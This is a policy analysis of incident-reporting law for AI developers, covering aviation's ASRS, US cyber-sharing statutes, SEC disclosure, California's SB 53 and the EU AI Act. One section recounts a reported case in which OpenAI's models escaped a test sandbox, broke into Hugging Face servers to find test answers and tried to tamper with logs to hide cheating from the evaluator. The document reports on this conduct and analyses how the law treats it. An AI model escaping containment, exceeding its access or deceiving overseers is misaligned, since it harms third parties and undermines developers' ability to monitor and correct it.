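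The effect on accidents is even harder to establish, because fatal crashes are rare and many other things have improved. Reynard, who directed ASRS when he wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, points to much better aircraft, navigation equipment and air traffic control. After the TWA crash, the FAA also moved to give controllers automatic warnings when an aircraft strayed from its proper altitude. If fewer planes later hit mountains near airports, those warnings could be the reason. NASA itself calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

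The National Research Council wrote in 2009 that no one had shown that changes in the number of minor incidents predict changes in fatal accidents. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter on the strengths and limits of incident reporting systems, adds that many reports only repeat well-known hazards and that the money might pay for other safety work. The Aviation Safety Reporting System is good evidence that protection from penalties can get people to report and that some of the hazards get fixed. It probably saves lives too, but there is no reliable estimate of how many.

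### Could NASA's role work for AI?

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary AI incident hub modelled partly on ASRS. The hub would be at NIST, the federal standards agency, because NIST works closely with industry and, like NASA, has no enforcement role. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report AI failures and security breaches, and could choose to share their names only with the hub's staff. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

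But the hub would lack one of NASA's main safeguards. Croxton and colleagues suggest that its staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking unspecified steps to limit retribution against companies that volunteer the information. If Northlake, the hypothetical AI developer, reported that its model had broken into a hospital supplier, it would again have to trust agencies that could punish it. To copy ASRS more closely, Congress would have to bar the hub from passing on Northlake's identity and bar enforcement agencies from using the report.

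Even then, removing Northlake's name might not hide its identity. Thousands of airline pilots file reports every month, so almost any of them could have written an account of a confusing runway sign. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so if a report described a model escaping from a hacking test, the date, the model's abilities or the design of the test could identify the developer. Removing those details could also remove what other developers need to learn. Aviation faced a milder version of this problem when ASRS left the make and model of aircraft out of its database until 1995, which would have made it harder for researchers to find a fault peculiar to one type of plane.

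A closer copy of ASRS would take reports from individual engineers as well as companies. ASRS mainly protects individuals, and Wei and Heim count at least eight separate voluntary programmes that the FAA runs for different groups of aviation workers. But an AI engineer has no pilot's licence to lose, and her main fear may be that her employer will fire or sue her. A government agency cannot remove that fear by waiving its own penalties, so Croxton and colleagues would add legal protection against retaliation.

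Pilots also have a stronger reason than Northlake to want the waiver, because other people often see their mistakes. Bond told Congress that an observer or another third party had reported six in ten of the ASRS incidents involving human error. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a wrong turn has good reason to file before the deadline. A theft of Northlake's weights may have no such witness, so a promise to waive penalties is worth less to the company.

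### Attackers and trade secrets

ASRS deals mainly with honest mistakes and doesn't protect reports of crimes or accidents, so copying its rules directly would offer little in the most serious AI cases. If a thief copied Northlake's weights, the report would describe a crime and go to the Justice Department with Northlake's name on it. If Northlake's model seriously damaged the hospital supplier's computers, the nearest aviation category would be an accident. The waiver would better suit a near miss, such as one in which the model found an open internet connection during a test but engineers stopped it before it entered anyone else's system.

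An AI scheme could extend protection to victims of theft, but it would have to handle their reports differently. A public warning about a mountain is harmless, but one about a weakness in Northlake's servers could help other thieves. The agency would also need to read reports sooner than NASA, which allows five working days for a first reading. Colonial Pipeline spoke to the FBI within hours of its attack. To chase a thief, the agency would need to keep Northlake's contact details and computer logs, which NASA's approach would require it to return or destroy.

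AI developers may also risk more than airlines do when competitors learn what they reported. A report about a confusing chart doesn't help a rival airline win passengers, and if one airline's crash makes people afraid of flying, the others may lose business too. An AI developer's incident report, however, might reveal how the company trains its models or how capable an unreleased model is. A neutral agency could remove some of these secrets before warning other companies, but its staff would need enough technical knowledge to recognise them.

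Secrecy is a weaker objection to reporting when the mistake is in the safety test rather than the model. Northlake could disclose that it had left an internet connection open and still keep its training methods secret, and its rivals would have good reason to check their own tests. United's pilots could likewise have warned TWA in 1974 without revealing anything of commercial value.

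## American cyber law: legal protection for companies that share

Two US laws protect companies that give the government information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that volunteer technical data about threats. Lawyers often call this law "CISA 2015", though it is separate from CISA, the agency. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 protects fuller reports and will make many of them compulsory once the government finishes the necessary rule. Neither law spares a company the penalty for poor security, whereas the aviation waiver can spare a pilot the penalty for the mistake itself.

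### What the 2015 Act protects

U.S. Congress' *Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2015) lets a company share "cyber threat indicators" with the government or with other companies, even where another law would forbid it. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as an attacker's method or the flaw they exploited. The definition also covers the harm an incident caused and a description of the information taken. If a thief copied Northlake's weights, the company could share the internet addresses the thief used and say which files were taken. It would first have to remove any personal information that it knew was not directly related to the threat.

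The liability shield in the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing or receiving an indicator. It also covers a company that monitors its own systems for threats. To be shielded when it shares data with the federal government, a company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system, which accepts emails, web forms and automated feeds. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations and for a regulated company talking to its regulator. A company that emailed the data only to the FBI might therefore lose the shield, though other protections in the Act would still apply.

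The Act also bars federal, state and local governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement action. Regulators may still use them to help write cybersecurity rules. Federal agencies may use the data only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes.

Journalists and competitors cannot get the shared data through federal or state public-records laws. Sharing an indicator with the federal government also does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection. That rule does not cover data shared with another company, so a company's lawyers have less reason to worry about sharing with CISA than with a competitor.

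Companies can exchange cyber threat indicators with one another without violating antitrust law, provided they do not use the exchange to fix prices or divide a market. AI developers that warn each other about attempted thefts, as members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to do, could rely on this exemption.

### What the 2015 Act leaves exposed

The Act works best for technical facts. Northlake could safely share the address of the server that received its weights. But an account of why its managers ignored an earlier warning is probably not "necessary to describe or identify" the threat, so the Act may not protect it. Other developers might still learn more from that account than from the address.

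Northlake could still face lawsuits and penalties over the theft itself. The Act preserves every other legal duty to give the government information, and lets agencies use the same facts if they obtain them through another lawful disclosure. The FTC could not build a case on Northlake's indicators, but it could demand the underlying logs. Because the ban on regulatory use protects only "lawful" activities, a state regulator that thought Northlake's weak security broke the law might also argue that the ban did not apply.

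Agencies may use shared indicators to prosecute espionage, theft of trade secrets and offences under the main federal hacking law. This helps Northlake if its model weights are stolen, because investigators can use its data against the thief. The list of crimes matters more when a company's own model causes the harm. Prosecutors might use the indicators Northlake shared about its model's break-in at a hospital supplier to support a hacking case against Northlake.

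A company also cannot choose a single confidential recipient. Data sent through the automated system goes to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are not on the list, but the Act allows the government to pass the data to other federal agencies. Some lawyers interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues assumed that information given to one agency would reach the others, and the statute gives that assumption some support.

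Congress wrote the Act's definitions before AI developers had much to steal. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, thinks the definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he calls for new ones to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model. The Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, so it may not cover distillation through ordinary consumer accounts.

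### A law that keeps expiring

Congress passed the 2015 Act with a ten-year term, and it expired on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for several days (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). An extension signed on 3 February renewed it until 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively to the first expiry (Mondaq, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*). Congress then extended it again in a temporary funding bill.

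As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The bill would also add a definition of AI and require the government to stay able to offer technical help to companies that use the shared data. In early December, negotiators were considering attaching the defence bill to the next temporary funding bill. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some senior lawmakers opposed this and that the defence bill might fail.

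Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has been the main obstacle to a long extension. He told Roll Call that he would support one if Congress also barred the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His objection has little to do with the terms of the protection. The leading Democrat on the committee has backed two bills that would extend the Act for ten years.

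Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it expires. The February extension also covered the gap left by the first lapse, but a lawyer advising a client in October 2025 could not have known Congress would do this. The cautious advice would have been to wait before sharing, and even a few weeks' delay can make an attacker's internet addresses useless as a warning.

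### The 2022 Act and its unfinished rule

Congress passed the 2022 Act the year after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The Act will require covered companies to report a major incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying. These deadlines do not yet apply, because they depend on a rule that CISA has to write.

CISA proposed the CIRCIA rule in April 2024 and was due to finish it by October 2025. It missed a later target of September 2026 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still under way on 10 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early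 2027 as the expected effective date.

The 2022 Act protects much more than technical indicators, as the table shows.

| | 2015 Act | 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Technical data about threats | Reports of incidents and ransom payments |
| Lawsuits it blocks | Those over sharing or receiving the data | Those based solely on submitting the report |
| Limit on regulators | No use against a company's lawful activities | No use against the company of facts known solely from its report to CISA |
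| Use in court | No general ban | No use of the report, or of documents written only to prepare it |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Legal privilege | Survives sharing with the federal government | Survives reporting to CISA |

The ban on using the report in court addresses companies' worry that they would be writing evidence against themselves. A plaintiff could not obtain Northlake's report or its drafts or use them as evidence. But the U.S. Code limits this protection to documents created "for the sole purpose" of reporting. Plaintiffs could still obtain an engineer's message saying that the thief had been inside for a month, even if Northlake copied its contents into the report.

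Despite the limit on regulators, a regulator may use facts from a company's report to CISA if it has expressly agreed to let companies file that report instead of reporting to the regulator. If a health regulator made such an agreement, Northlake could file one report instead of two, but would lose its protection against that regulator. It would still lack protection if it reported to the regulator and asked CISA to accept a copy, because CISA would no longer be the only source of the facts.

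This makes easier reporting conflict with safer reporting. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies want less paperwork during an attack, as Colonial's chief executive told the Senate. But if agencies reduce it by accepting one another's reports, a company's lawyers may prefer to file separately.

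CISA must also share incident reports with other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, and the limits on use apply to those agencies too. Investigators can still pursue crimes arising out of a reported incident, though the report itself could not be evidence at a trial. CISA must leave out the victim's name when it warns other operators or the public.

### How CISA can pursue a silent company

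A company that does not report can still keep most of these protections if it answers CISA's first request for information. CISA may send this request if it has reason to believe that the company has hidden a covered incident, and the reply receives the same protection as a report. If CISA gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it may issue a subpoena. It can pass the subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the company. A court can hold a company in contempt for defying the subpoena, but the U.S. Code sets no fine for missing the original reporting deadline.

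This arrangement makes cooperation safer than resistance once CISA suspects something, but it gives a company less reason to report a breach it thinks will stay secret. If Northlake thinks nobody will learn of the theft, it can stay silent and still answer if CISA writes, which CISA may never have a reason to do after the theft of a file.

### Whether AI developers are covered

Neither Act mentions AI developers, but the 2015 Act protects any private company. The 2022 Act's reporting duty applies to companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include information technology but not AI as a separate sector. CISA's proposal would cover any company in these sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and some smaller ones, including those that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to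 report.

The largest AI developers would probably have to report under those terms, because they sell software services, employ thousands of people and in some cases supply federal agencies. But no developer can be certain until the final rule appears. The proposal relies on official descriptions of the sectors, many of them from 2015, and CISA may narrow the definition after complaints from industry and Congress, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

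A theft of weights would probably qualify as a major incident, because the proposal includes a substantial loss of confidentiality, even when the thief takes no personal data. This would close much of the gap left by state breach laws. OpenAI's 2023 breach is a harder case, because the hacker took employees' discussions but no model, and OpenAI would have had to decide whether that loss was substantial.

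The duty to report falls on the company that experiences the incident, which works badly when the intruder is an AI model. If Northlake's model broke into the hospital supplier, the supplier would have to report the break-in, provided the rule covered the supplier and the supplier knew about it. Northlake might know much more but have no clear duty to tell CISA, unless its own systems had also suffered a major incident.

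Northlake could still report voluntarily. The Act gives voluntary reports the same protections as compulsory ones, and that section does not require the final rule to be in force first. The liability shield is less certain because it refers to reports that conform to that rule.

### Sharing fell while the 2015 Act was in force

The 2015 Act requires inspectors general to review the sharing of threat data every two years. In September 2024, the Homeland Security inspector general published *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, an audit of Automated Indicator Sharing. This free CISA service passes threat indicators between computers so that what one organisation discovers can quickly help others block the same attacker.

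The number of participants fell by 56%, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. The legal protection did not change over this period, so it was not enough by itself to keep companies in the programme.

The inspector general attributed much of the fall in indicators to one important federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system. The number of indicators fell by 93% while the number of participants fell by 56%, which fits the loss of a large contributor. The auditors also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the organisations that supplied data.

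The audit is therefore poor evidence that companies distrusted the legal protection, since a government agency did not need protection from liability. It also starts from a high point, because the previous audit had found growth in 2019 and 2020. Companies that left may have moved to private exchanges or telephoned the FBI, which the audit would not have counted. The audit does show that a sharing system needs reliable suppliers and useful data as well as legal protection. The previous audit had found that many indicators came with too little context to act on.

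The lapses in the 2015 Act provide another test, because the protection disappeared for six weeks while most other conditions stayed the same. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials and executives worried during the first lapse that the government might be receiving less information. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* later reported that the effect on sharing appeared limited. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

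His alliance consists of companies that had already decided to share, so he was well placed to see whether they stopped but less likely to notice companies that never began. Companies may also have expected Congress to restore the law, so six weeks without protection is a weaker test than a permanent repeal would be.

Industry groups argue that the protection still matters for new programmes. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that, in a July letter, they said Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for flaws found by AI tools, would be "fundamentally at risk" if the Act expired. Mondaq credits the Act with helping the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. The FBI praised the cooperation in that case, but nobody knows how much the companies would have shared without the Act.

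Recent cuts may have reduced what companies get back for reporting. Daniel says CISA now sends fewer alerts, which he attributes to lower staffing and budgets. Fewer alerts reduce A in the earlier reporting formula, the value of the help a company receives. Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its incident form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques, according to Mascellino. The extra detail could improve CISA's warnings, but only if the agency has enough staff to read the forms and send the warnings.

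### A helpful agency and a securities regulator

Jen Easterly, who directed CISA from 2021 to January 2025, often told companies that the agency did not want to blame or shame victims, or to "stab the wounded". CISA's public page on the 2022 Act takes a similar approach, explaining that reports will let the agency send help to victims, spot trends and warn other possible targets.

CISA has good reason to keep this promise, because companies would stop calling if it punished them. But Easterly could speak only for her own agency. A publicly traded company must also satisfy the SEC, whose job is to protect investors. Under an SEC rule that took effect in December 2023, a company must disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

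The announcement must describe the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it may leave out technical details that would hinder the response. A company may delay it if the attorney general finds that immediate disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, and it obtained two such delays before announcing the theft in July. A listed company that contacts the FBI early can therefore get more time to disclose, as well as help with the investigation.

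The rule can also make lawyers nervous about reporting to CISA. Suppose Northlake, a publicly traded company, tells CISA on Monday that a thief has its weights, then waits three weeks to tell investors. The SEC may ask why it took so long to decide that the loss was material. Under the 2022 Act, the SEC could not use the report against Northlake if the report was its only source. But it could demand the emails and meeting notes from that Monday, which might contain the same facts.

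Criminals could also use the rule to put pressure on companies. In November 2023, before the new duty was in force, the ransomware gang ALPHV said it had complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not announced the gang's attack.

### The SolarWinds case

The SEC's best-known cybersecurity case arose from the 2020 attack through SolarWinds software. In October 2023, a year after a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. It accused them of overstating the company's security before the attack and of playing down the damage afterwards. Brown was the first security chief the SEC had sued over a company's statements about its cybersecurity.

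The SEC relied heavily on the company's own records. SolarWinds had stated on its website that it used strong passwords and access controls, while employees had described serious weaknesses in messages and presentations. A confidential report to CISA would not have protected these records, because staff had written them for other reasons long before the attack became public.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claims about how SolarWinds announced the attack, which he said relied on hindsight and speculation. He also rejected the SEC's argument that its power over internal accounting controls extended to ordinary cybersecurity failures. He let the fraud claims about the website statement continue. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims against SolarWinds and Brown, and it cannot bring them again.

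The outcome should reassure companies that announce an attack quickly while they are still investigating it. It is less reassuring for companies that have described their security as much better than their staff know it to be. The SEC also said that dropping the case did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. By the time the SEC dropped it, SolarWinds and Brown had spent two years defending themselves.

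In October 2024, four other victims of the same attack, all technology companies, paid penalties to settle with the SEC over what they had told investors about it. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. According to the SEC, Unisys had described the risk of a breach as hypothetical even though it knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of data. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the SEC was second-guessing companies over details that did not matter to investors.

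The SEC had itself tried a limited safe harbour. In June 2021 its enforcement staff wrote to companies that the SolarWinds attack might have affected. They offered not to recommend penalties for past failures to disclose the attack if a company volunteered the facts. But they also asked about other breaches since October 2019, which the offer did not cover. In September, Reuters reported that companies feared exposing incidents they had never announced. The offer might therefore have appealed less to companies with several undisclosed breaches than to those with only one.

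### Why lawyers discount one agency's promise

A company's lawyer has to consider every authority that might learn about a breach, including those that have not promised the company any protection. CISA's promise does not bind the SEC, the FTC or the states, which can still demand the original records. A developer with defence contracts might also have to report the breach to the Department of War within 72 hours, under separate rules.

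Suppose reporting the theft would cost Northlake $10 million. Regulators and plaintiffs using the report itself would account for $3 million. The other $7 million would come from legal work, lost business and investigations based on other records. If the 2022 Act works perfectly, it removes the $3 million, but the remaining $7 million is still more than the $6 million Northlake expects to lose by hiding the theft.

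The lawyer may also doubt that the protection will work perfectly. Courts have not yet had to decide whether a regulator learned a fact "solely" from a report to CISA, or whether an engineer wrote a memo for the "sole purpose" of preparing one. If the lawyer assumes that the Act will remove only half of the $3 million, reporting costs $8.5 million. This assumption may be too pessimistic, especially if the lawyer benefits from caution, but public assurances from CISA's director cannot remove the doubt. Congress could reduce it by limiting what other agencies may do after a company reports, though a limit broad enough to cover the original records would also protect companies that had been careless or dishonest.

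## The Hugging Face incident and the laws that did not clearly require a report

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who had caused it. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, although no US law clearly required it to report the incident. Lawyers disagree about whether European law required a report.

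### Who knew what in July

The models got out of a test environment that should have had no internet access and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the test answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish, using a model the company could not identify. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

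Hugging Face had also filed a criminal complaint about the attack with law enforcement before anyone knew that the intruder came from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether his company would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

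In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI set out when it had learned of its models' role.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
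| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its models had saved, and the two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore first got in touch because it might have been one of the victims. It went public about a day after finding evidence that it was the source, much faster than Uber did in 2016 or OpenAI did after the 2023 breach. But by then it had little chance of keeping the secret. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, and Delangue said his company had already suspected a leading AI developer, according to DW.

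OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the models. In May an internal team saw one of them gain unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the company found that models had taken control of part of its research systems. The next day it told the maker of the affected software about the flaw, and on 7 July it restarted its hacking tests. An aviation-style scheme would have invited reports of these events as near misses.

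### What OpenAI volunteered

The first statement from OpenAI (2026) was short and preliminary. A week later the company added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it was notifying the services' owners. According to the August report, the models had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

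OpenAI was unusually open about what its models did, but less open about what its managers knew. The security firm CrowdStrike checked its findings, and OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour and publish their own report. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues found that companies often use this arrangement to protect legal privilege.

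A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company did not say publicly which US agencies it had contacted or how much it had told them.

### Three kinds of incident that require harm

California's AI law, SB 53, has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, so neither could have applied in July. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that all three laws define a critical safety incident the same way. The case therefore also shows what the two later laws are likely to miss.

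The table applies the definition's four categories to the Hugging Face incident and to a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

| Category | Hugging Face incident | Theft of weights, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, causing death or bodily injury | No | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No | No |
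| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | No |

Mayer Brown (2025) summarises the threshold for a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. If that cost $5 million, the property threshold would be 200 times higher.

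The third category comes closest to what happened, since the models spent days doing things that OpenAI had tried to prevent. But nobody was hurt, so it does not matter whether OpenAI had lost control of them in the legal sense. If the same models had disrupted a hospital's systems and injured one patient, OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

The fourth category is the only one that does not require harm to anyone. A developer must report if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against it to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that each of these elements is uncertain, so it is doubtful that the incident qualifies.

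When they wrote in July, there was no public evidence that the models had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI reported in August that the models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs so that the evaluator would not realise they had cheated, and that they were explicit about this in their written reasoning. It is now hard to deny that the models attempted deception. OpenAI could still argue that they were trying to fool the system that marked their answers, not to subvert the company's controls or monitoring. The state could reply that OpenAI's staff would also need accurate logs to find out what a model had done.

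The law's exception for evaluations covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exception, and the wording supports them. KQED read the exception more broadly, reporting that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

They consider the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the incident caused limited financial harm and was far from a disaster. The argument that the incident met this requirement is stronger than they acknowledge. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale harm from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's models had done both on a smaller scale, and the company called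 the incident unprecedented.

But the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk. A model's attempt to delete a log to hide a stolen test answer is only weak evidence that it might cause a billion dollars of damage. The Act also sets no threshold for a "material" increase. If the chance of a catastrophe rose from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, it would double but still be tiny.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the office had concluded the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI published the evidence of attempted deception 16 days later, and no court has considered the question, but the office's conclusion is still the more natural reading of the law. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that no AI breakout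 has yet clearly met the definition, including an OpenAI agent's later breach of an Australian Medicare portal.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition requires a report only after the developer has established whether a model was deceptive or how dangerous it has become, which may take a long investigation. The state wants reports so that it can learn these things itself. A developer that is unsure, or prefers not to know, can decide alone that it has nothing to report.

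### When stolen weights become reportable

Under the same definition, a theft of weights could go unreported for months or forever. Suppose a thief copies the weights of Northlake's newest model in March, and Northlake discovers this in April. Nobody has been hurt, so Northlake does not have to tell California. In September, criminals use the copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The theft is now a critical safety incident, but Northlake must report it only if it learns that the attackers used its model, which the hospital may never find out.

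SB 53's faster deadline for emergencies does not solve this problem. A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft does not become a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. Northlake could know in April that a criminal group had its model and was preparing to attack hospitals, and still have no duty to report under the Act.

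The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have covered the theft or escape of model weights, even with no injury, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version adopted California's narrower definition. Arnold and Llerena recommend that states require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm has occurred, because after a disaster the government will already know something has gone wrong.

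California does receive some earlier warning about dangerous models. Mayer Brown notes that large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Officials could learn from such a summary that Northlake had a model capable of attacking hospitals, but the company would not have to mention in it that someone had stolen the model.

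### What California offers and threatens

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The California report can contain just the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description. Arnold and Llerena think such a report would leave out most of what officials need, including how long the developer took to notice the problem and whether it had ignored earlier warnings.

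The maximum civil penalty in California is $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. It applies only to large developers, which the Act defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small compared with the other costs in the reporting formula. Northlake expected to lose $6 million by hiding a theft, based on a 20% chance of a $30 million loss. If California's law covered the theft, the maximum penalty would raise the expected cost of hiding it to only $6.2 million, well below the $10 million cost of reporting.

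In return, *SB 53* exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The state receives the reports through a confidential channel, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Act, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, allows officials to share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity.

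The Act does not limit how reports can be used, so the attorney general, who can sue developers under SB 53, may read a report and use its contents. California's confidentiality may reassure developers worried about publicity, but it does little to address the fear of being sued by the state. The 2022 federal Act will protect reports to CISA much more strongly.

SB 53 also protects some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. An engineer in Leopold Aschenbrenner's position might now be protected if he went to the state instead of his board. He would need reasonable cause to believe the danger was specific and substantial, so a general complaint about weak security might not qualify.

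### Europe's broader duty

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must do this "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not compel developers to cooperate until 2 August 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. That date was 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

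The Act recognises four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). These thresholds are lower than California's, since one serious injury or a serious financial loss might be enough. But the Act does not mention break-ins. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face incident qualifies, because it did not clearly cause any of the four harms. They add that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

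A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

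OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. The code also lists copying model weights as a cybersecurity breach, so Northlake would have to report the theft of its weights within five days even if nobody had been hurt. The American state laws do not require this. A developer that had not signed the code could still argue that the theft did not meet the Act's own definition.

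The penalties are much larger than in the United States. The Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If Northlake had a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million. It would already lose $30 million if the theft came out, so adding the maximum fine would raise the expected cost of hiding from $6 million to $18 million. Reporting, at $10 million, would then be cheaper.

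That calculation assumes that exposure would certainly bring the maximum fine. If Northlake's lawyers put the chance at one in four, the expected cost of hiding would be $9 million, and the company would stay silent. It would report only if they put the chance above one in three. Doubt about what the law covers can therefore make a large penalty much less effective.

### Models that are not yet on the market

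The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell outside the reporting duty for this reason.

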